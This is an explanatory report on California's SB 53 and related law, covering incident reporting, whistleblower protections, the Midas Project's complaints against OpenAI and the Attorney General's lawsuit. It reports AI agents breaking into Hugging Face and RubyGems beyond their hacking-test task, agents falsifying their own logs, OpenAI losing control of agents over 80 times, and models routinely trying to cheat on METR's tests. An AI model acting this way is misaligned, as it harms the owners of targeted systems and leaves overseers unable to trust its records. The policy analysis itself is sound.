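Whether such events are reportable can depend on luck. A break-in at a health portal could become a reportable loss of control if it delayed someone's treatment and injured them, even though the model's actions were the same.

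OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the European Union's AI Office. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret it to include serious cybersecurity breaches, which gives companies a clearer reason to report. But OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. LawAI suggested that uncertainty about the scope of the EU duty may have been part of the reason.

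### Calls for independent investigations and preserved evidence

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) argues that reporting laws should not depend on voluntary disclosures like those that revealed the recent incidents. It recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. SB 53 already covers incidents from internal use, but only if they meet its narrow definition.

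LawAI proposes replacing that definition with a list of observable events. A developer would have to report any autonomous cyberattack by one of its models, and any case in which a model got around the developer's controls, whether or not harm resulted. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, so nobody would need to know how much computing power was used to train a model. The proposal responds to Governor Newsom's September order, covered in a later section, which asked for an updated definition.

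But models often get around controls. METR has found that they routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and a literal reading of LawAI's proposal could make many of those attempts reportable. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, which would reduce the work for both the companies and Cal OES. Cal OES would still need enough staff to read the reports.

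GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Lindsay assured legislators that OpenAI was not marking its own homework. The company gave outsiders unusual access but limited their review. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, their report explains much more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI kept the test running after the alert of 27 June.

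LawAI wants Cal OES to have the power to demand records and testimony, though it acknowledges that California's Department of Justice already has general investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack. But such investigations depend on a prosecutor choosing to act, and a prosecutor looking for violations may not ask the same questions as an investigator trying to prevent the next incident.

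Mandatory investigations could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its logs without any known order from the state, and it might have been less willing to do so if each discovery had led to an outside inquiry. To address this, GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and candidly.

In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, LaRoche (2026) criticizes the state laws for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted text but not incident records. A company could therefore delete its logs on its normal schedule without violating the act, although other laws might require it to keep them once a lawsuit or investigation was likely.

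The faked logs make this gap more serious. If an agent can falsify its own logs, investigators need independent records to check them against, such as network traffic data. GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve, and LawAI proposes requiring developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

Companies could object to the cost, since Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI and its advisers were working through billions of agent actions. Limiting the duty to reportable incidents would lower the cost, but under the present definition of a reportable incident, the duty might not have covered any of the incidents described here. A workable rule would probably need to apply as soon as a company suspected a serious failure, before it had decided whether the law required a report.

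### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the break-in

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, the bill he wrote before SB 53, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024.

AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* partly supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of several means, including a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI asked its agents to solve a hacking test, not to attack Hugging Face, so their behavior fits that description well. The definition did not require anyone to be hurt or deceived.

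SB 1047 would have removed several obstacles to requiring a report, but the hardest would have remained, because the incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that a break-in with limited losses does not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

Supporters of the bill, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, also argue that it might have helped prevent the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that California could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to do more to prevent loss of control. The supporters' argument is plausible but hard to test. An annual audit might have missed a weakness that the agents first exploited in May, but it might also have led OpenAI to adopt stricter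 rules for responding to alerts like the one in June.

Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed. Two members of Congress who had urged him to veto SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that regulation would work better at the federal level. Newsom had objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A similar objection could be made to SB 53's computing threshold.

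## Internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections

California learned about the AI incidents of summer 2026 mainly because companies chose to disclose them. Employees could also provide such information. In March 2025, SB 53 consisted only of whistleblower rules and a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing platform, according to the California Legislature. The enacted law kept the whistleblower rules in a changed form.

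### What section 1107.1 protects

California's whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of its Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. Whether the section protects a report depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to covered employees, whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two readings of this definition. The broad reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. The narrow reading includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. The definition's broad wording suggests that it covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

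The Labor Code's definitions are broader than those that govern companies' reports to the state. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows that catastrophic risk in the Code means a risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, so a covered employee can report a danger from a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI quotes a definition of critical safety incident that also includes theft of model weights that causes property loss but no injuries, which strengthens the case that security staff are covered.

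The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. An employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected, but the standard for danger is high. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough and that employees can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill. A cyberattack that threatened $1 billion in property but no one's safety might not qualify either, because the section protects reports of danger to "public health or safety".

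Covered employees can report to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list does not include Cal OES or journalists, and it might not include members of Congress, because the section doesn't define "federal authority".

Companies also cannot use rules or contracts to prevent such reports. The section also bans retaliation but does not define it. Firing or demoting someone would clearly count, but a court might have to decide whether leaving an employee out of meetings does.

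Suppose a covered employee reports a danger to the Attorney General in March and loses her job in a layoff in May. If she sues, she must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Even if the layoff was genuine, the company would have to explain why it included her.

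A court can issue a temporary order against the company if there is reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. When deciding, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, damages.

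California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a hundredth of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's other rules. The main deterrent is therefore the threat of a lawsuit by the employee.

### An engineer outside the safety team

A software engineer who maintains the billing system at a large frontier developer might find evidence that the company's newest model can attack hospital networks without human help. She is probably not a covered employee, because her job does not involve critical safety incidents, so section 1107.1 would not protect her if she told the Attorney General only that the model is dangerous.

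California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would not protect her either, because it covers only reports of illegal conduct. It applies to almost every employer in the state and to reports about almost any law, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*.

Her position improves if she also learns that the company promised in its framework to test for this ability before release but skipped the test. Failing to follow the framework violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects her if she reports the failure. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not covered. The general law also protects her if she refuses to do something illegal, such as helping to hide the skipped test.

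| | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 (general law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Covered employees | All employees |
| Danger without a violation | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | No |
| Violation of SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Violation of other laws | No | Yes |
| Report to the Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| Report to Cal OES | Not listed | Yes |
| Report to a supervisor | Yes | Yes |

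The engineer's protection thus depends partly on how her employer worded its framework. If the company wrote only that it "may" test for hacking ability, skipping the test doesn't break a promise, so she has no violation to report. Vague frameworks therefore leave most employees with less they can safely report.

Contractors have less protection than the engineer, because both sections cover only employees. This gap is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. Outside organizations that test models have no protection from retaliation under SB 53.

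### Criticism of the late amendments

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press in December 2025, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The California Legislature dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the Governor signed the bill, and lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* also objected to the limits on which employees and harms the law covers, and warned that they could discourage people with reasonable concerns.

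The state could have protected everyone and still given more weight to reports from employees who work on critical safety incidents. The argument for protecting only those employees is that they are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. But a mistaken report takes the Attorney General's office some time to handle, while an employee who fears losing her job may not report a real danger at all.

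Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law, so an employee who reported it had little protection. Now any employee who reports this to the state is legally protected, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole.

### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must run a "reasonable" anonymous reporting channel, but the section does not define "reasonable". The developer must also send monthly updates, which it can do only if the system lets both sides exchange messages without revealing who the employee is.

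The company must share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. The section does not expressly forbid the company from sharing the report with that person, which is a weakness because an accused executive may be able to guess who made it.

A covered employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an honest employee with weak evidence could use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished her. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who made a report, which is easier if only a small safety team may use the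 channel.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It is also unclear which companies had to run an internal reporting channel when the duty began. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

### What the companies have done

The table draws on OpenAI's policy, assessments by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. The index includes companies' answers to a survey.

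| Company | Is the policy public? | Who runs the channel or receives reports | Contractors | If a senior officer is accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance team | May use it | No separate procedure in the policy |
| Anthropic | Only for its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Protected, according to the survey | Reports about that officer go to the company's president |
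| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is | Several recipients named in the code | Protected under the code | Separate channel, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | Compliance or legal department | Protected, according to the survey | No separate channel found |

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a longer one on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and lists the Attorney General's hotline for reporting violations of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. Staff can also report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which lets the Compliance team reply without learning who they are.

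OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and reports of AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, which includes breaking the law, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and to say when its review is finished, and it states that the review is not a formal investigation. An employee who reports a dangerous model without alleging a violation therefore gets the weaker promise. However, SB 53 requires monthly updates in both cases if the employee is covered.

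Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of the law, which should include failures to follow its legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework. It has not published the internal policy, so outsiders cannot read how it handles complaints about those failures.

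Under the whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published in December 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer received reports, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Jared Kaplan held that post at the time. This arrangement has a drawback, because a complaint that the company is breaking the policy he oversees may amount to criticism of him, even if it does not accuse him personally. Anthropic updated the whistleblowing policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

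Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI framework. All reports would eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. The institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect. Meta also said that its existing policy covers such concerns, so the unfinished procedure does not prove that the company was late. But employees may hesitate to report concerns about the Chief AI Officer through the new procedure if it has no exception for them.

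xAI has no public policy. It has stated that its employees have protections when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". SB 53 protects more than that, because a danger does not have to be imminent and an employee can report a violation that endangers nobody. An xAI employee who relied on the company's statement could underestimate her rights, although the company must separately notify covered employees of them.

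### How outside groups rated the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. The items draw on international standards and include some specific to AI. The institute used public documents and survey answers, and gave no points where it had no information. The table shows its 2026 scores for the five American companies, followed by the averages from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), published before SB 53 took effect.

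| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average, 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Average, 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

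The rise in scores is weak evidence that SB 53 improved the policies. Google's average went up by 0.7 even though Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, so some of the increase probably comes from how the institute graded. Meta's gain is much larger and came partly from the AI safety provisions, where its score went from 0 to 8, but Meta's full policy is not public, so outsiders cannot check it.

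Some individual scores are also doubtful. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting in 2026, down from 10, although its policy describes such a system. OpenAI received 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but the policy doesn't describe one. It says only that Compliance may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations and may escalate safety concerns to another board committee.

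AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared OpenAI's new policy on raising concerns with 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight. It concluded that the policy met SB 53's core requirements for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and external reporting. But the policy did not commit OpenAI to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, yearly notices of employees' rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

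These omissions do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the law. SB 53 requires the company to send the updates and reports, but its policy does not have to promise them. The law also lets a company post a permanent notice instead of sending one each year, and it does not require a separate process for complaints about leaders. Still, employees who don't know they are entitled to a monthly update are unlikely to complain if they don't receive one.

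AIWI rates openness separately from quality. AIWI's *AI Companies* uses three levels:

- At level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy.
- At level 1, it publishes the policy.
- At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation.

None of the six AI companies that AIWI rated had reached level 2. The standard is achievable, since the Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, which neither group rated, among the large companies that are highly transparent about their whistleblowing systems. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its own system, but AIWI had no details of what it would measure. The Information reported that a company, which neither side has named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for publication, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and others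 had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections.

Employees may not use a reporting policy even if it is well written. In interviews with current and former staff at leading AI companies, AIWI found that many did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or harm their careers.

That fear has some basis. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if internal reports carried no extra risk. The higher percentage among retaliation cases suggests some added risk, but the two figures describe different groups of people. AIWI advises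 employees to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally, partly because a company's policy may not give them rights they can enforce in court.

### Disputes, reports to the state and other states' laws

The Future of Life Institute also tracks disputes between AI companies and employees who raise concerns. Its record, which runs to 3 June 2026, does not describe any of them as a claim under SB 53, and the recent cases it lists show how much lies outside the law:

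- OpenAI fired an executive in January after she opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination as its reason. Even if her objection had played a part, it did not concern a catastrophic risk.
- An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claimed in a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. California's Labor Code would not normally apply to a job in Britain.
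- Meta obtained an arbitration order that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public, even about catastrophic risks.

Employees who report to the Attorney General need someone there who can assess their claims. The office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law gives the office no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation, so it may still be unable to do much about such dangers.

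The Attorney General's first annual report on these disclosures, due from 1 January 2027, will include reports from covered employees, so it may leave out people like the billing engineer. It will not show how often employees used the companies' internal channels, because companies do not have to send internal reports to the state.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law is stronger than California's in two ways. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken the law. The danger can be to a single person. In New York, the billing engineer could therefore be protected for reporting the model's hacking ability without first finding a broken promise in the company's framework. Illinois followed California more closely by including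 both the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel in its law.

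## Complaints against OpenAI and enforcement by the Attorney General

The two main public allegations that a company broke SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, rather than from employees. It accused OpenAI in February 2026 and again in September of not following its own safety framework. OpenAI maintains that it complies with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced any action on either complaint, but in November he sued OpenAI under older laws over the hacking of Hugging Face and similar incidents.

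### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which presumably served as its SB 53 framework at the time. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the policy requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

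These misalignment safeguards differ from safeguards against misuse. A misuse safeguard, such as a filter that refuses a criminal's request for malware, does little if a model doing an ordinary coding job starts breaking into systems nobody asked it to attack.

OpenAI replied that it needed the misalignment safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had explained this in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, and it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

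### Whether OpenAI needed the safeguards

The Midas Project's reading is closer to Nolan's description of the framework, which ties the safeguards to high cyber risk and does not mention autonomy as a further condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, also wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because the framework dated from April 2025 but OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

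OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale. A model that can hack but soon loses track of what it is doing is unlikely to run a long, covert campaign against its developer, so safeguards against such a campaign may add little. But a model may not need to stay on task for long to do damage. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved later OpenAI models, lasted only about two and a half days.

Even if OpenAI's reading of the wording is correct, it must also be right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". In discussing hacking tests, OpenAI wrote that the model could make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" by using compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model can keep going. It also found the model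 proficient in autonomous operations. These statements don't prove that the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, since a hacking exercise might take hours and OpenAI might have days or weeks in mind. The Midas Project added that the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and critics could argue that it handled this uncertainty less cautiously than its uncertainty about hacking. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "High" cyber threshold, but it treated the model as "High" because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks and the company could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, it was satisfied that the model had not demonstrated the capability. If it had been as cautious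 about autonomy as about hacking, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading. OpenAI could answer that it was equally cautious, and that the model passed the warning thresholds for hacking but not those for autonomy. Settling that would require the results of the autonomy tests and the thresholds OpenAI set for them.

A court would also have to decide which side benefits from unclear wording in a framework, because SB 53 doesn't specify. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading. But they are also reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favor OpenAI.

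The date of any violation is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) later described the disputed measure as safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". If internal use triggers the requirement, OpenAI might have needed the safeguards once its own staff began using the model widely, even if that was before the public release. After the Hugging Face incident, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

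### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which has been OpenAI's SB 53 framework since May 2026. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published any tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. With four categories per release, 12 ratings were missing. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

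OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and said it shared its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI did not explain the missing tiers in this reply. It treated the newer framework as a guide to what it already does, but SB 53 requires the company to comply with that framework, whichever policy it considers more important.

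The gap is smaller for some risks than for others. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The company explained that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That closely matches the Frontier Governance Framework's description of Tier 3, so a reader could work out the missing cyber rating. Forlini also reported that each tier has its own mitigations, but the framework attaches no particular safeguards to the cyber tiers, so the missing rating doesn't show that OpenAI skipped a safeguard.

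The Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI did test for related problems. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment section with tests of whether good behavior carries over to new situations, including a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the section's caveats, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". But the tests don't show which tier OpenAI thinks the model belongs in. The omission stands out because OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

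OpenAI could argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, and that it assigned them internally. That might answer the charge that it broke its framework, but SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer's transparency report to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If OpenAI rated Astra's loss-of-control risk, the rating was a result that the summary arguably should have included. If it did not, it broke its framework's promise to assign tiers. The argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, most of which falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

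### What the Attorney General would have to prove

The Midas Project can publish allegations, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. He could accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, of making a false or misleading statement, or both.

A failure to follow the framework is the simpler case because the Attorney General would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe or that OpenAI's failure was intentional. The table applies the main points to each complaint.

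| Point to prove | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was a large frontier developer | Little doubt | Little doubt |
| The document was its SB 53 framework | Probably, since no other OpenAI policy of this kind was in place | Yes, OpenAI named it as such |
| The framework applied to the model | Yes, OpenAI assessed the model under it | Yes, if the promise covers each new model, as Forlini reported |
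| The framework required the step | Disputed | Assigning tiers, yes; publishing them, less clear |
| OpenAI did not take the step | Its defense was that it did not need to | It published no tiers, but may have assigned them internally |

OpenAI might also dispute that these models exceed the act's computing threshold.

The September complaint looks easier to prove because OpenAI chose the tiers and named the document that contains them, and anyone can check whether a system card mentions them. If the Midas Project is right, the February complaint describes a more serious failure, a missing safeguard rather than a missing rating.

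To prove a false statement, the Attorney General would have to show that something OpenAI said about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework was materially false or misleading. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a company announces that it has switched on every safeguard in its framework, but one is off. If the executive who made the announcement had checked with the safety team and been wrongly told in writing that every safeguard was on, the exception would probably apply. If she believed the claim but had not asked anyone, she would have acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. If she knew the safeguard was off, the exception would not protect the company, even if she had worded the announcement carefully.

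OpenAI's statement in February that it was "confident" in its compliance would be hard to challenge, because the company had published its interpretation of its framework and its own experts supported it. It might be easier to challenge the statement in the system card that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those included the misalignment safeguards, the statement was incomplete. But OpenAI explained in the same card why it thought it did not need the misalignment safeguards, so readers could find out that the statement did not cover them.

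The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. A company that misreads its framework in good faith has still violated it, although the Attorney General could treat the violation as less severe and seek a smaller penalty. OpenAI's argument that the wording is ambiguous therefore helps it much more against a claim that it misled the public than against a claim that it failed to follow the framework, unless a court accepts OpenAI's interpretation.

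Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged February violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow their own plans. OpenAI could have avoided most of the first dispute by adding a sentence about autonomy to the framework before the release.

### The Attorney General's AI program

A week after the first complaint became public, Bonta told Reuters (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026) that he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" to increase his office's expertise. He gave the examples of chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover such conversations. The Legislature was then considering a bill that would require the office to set up such a program.

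When Nolan asked about the Midas Project's complaint, Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may therefore have considered the allegations without saying so publicly.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta has influence over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring plan. Its agreement with Bonta, dated 27 October 2025, left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the deal.

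The agreement is binding and contains security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. If the committee must review every model, the commitment has no computing threshold and could cover an internal model that SB 53 might not, though the agreement binds only OpenAI.

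The agreement also gave the foundation a year to appoint a director who does not sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* graded this as meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. These directors must put the nonprofit's mission first while also trying to raise the company's value for investors.

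Other critics want Bonta to use the agreement more actively. Economic Security California and its allies in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to evaluate whether the foundation's governance and the way it keeps its commitments provide enough independent oversight. Not For Private Gain cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning sign that this oversight may be insufficient. The attack alone does not show whether the foundation's directors failed to supervise the company or whether it happened despite their supervision. The records of the committee that reviews each model would be better evidence.

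### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

By early September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the attack. He said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and that he was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law. According to Shopifreaks, he listed consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 does not fall clearly under any of these areas, and Cal OES had already told legislators that the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold.

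At the end of September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), broadly described the subject of the investigation as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It also mentioned continued monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with "California laws", a phrase broad enough to include SB 53. Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). He has not announced a formal investigation of Anthropic.

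### The lawsuit of 16 November

Less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint makes four main accusations:

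- OpenAI assured users and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when its safeguards were inadequate.
- It failed to comply with its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
- It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company gave to Bonta's office.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

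OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI companies had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company said it took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta did have similar incidents, but that does not answer the accusation that OpenAI ignored warning signs in its own tests. The figure of 80 is hard to compare with the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, because a company can lose control of an agent without the agent breaking into anyone's systems.

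The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or obstructs a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests are a public nuisance because everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer must now bear the cost of protection against them. OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a limited number of organizations, which have their own legal remedies, and not the public at large.

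These laws have practical advantages over SB 53 in this case. Bonta doesn't need to prove how much computing power OpenAI used to train the models, or connect the attack to a catastrophic risk. He can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while the only remedy SB 53 expressly gives him is a civil penalty. Under SB 53, he could seek that penalty if OpenAI broke a promise about testing in its framework, but not if the promise itself was weak.

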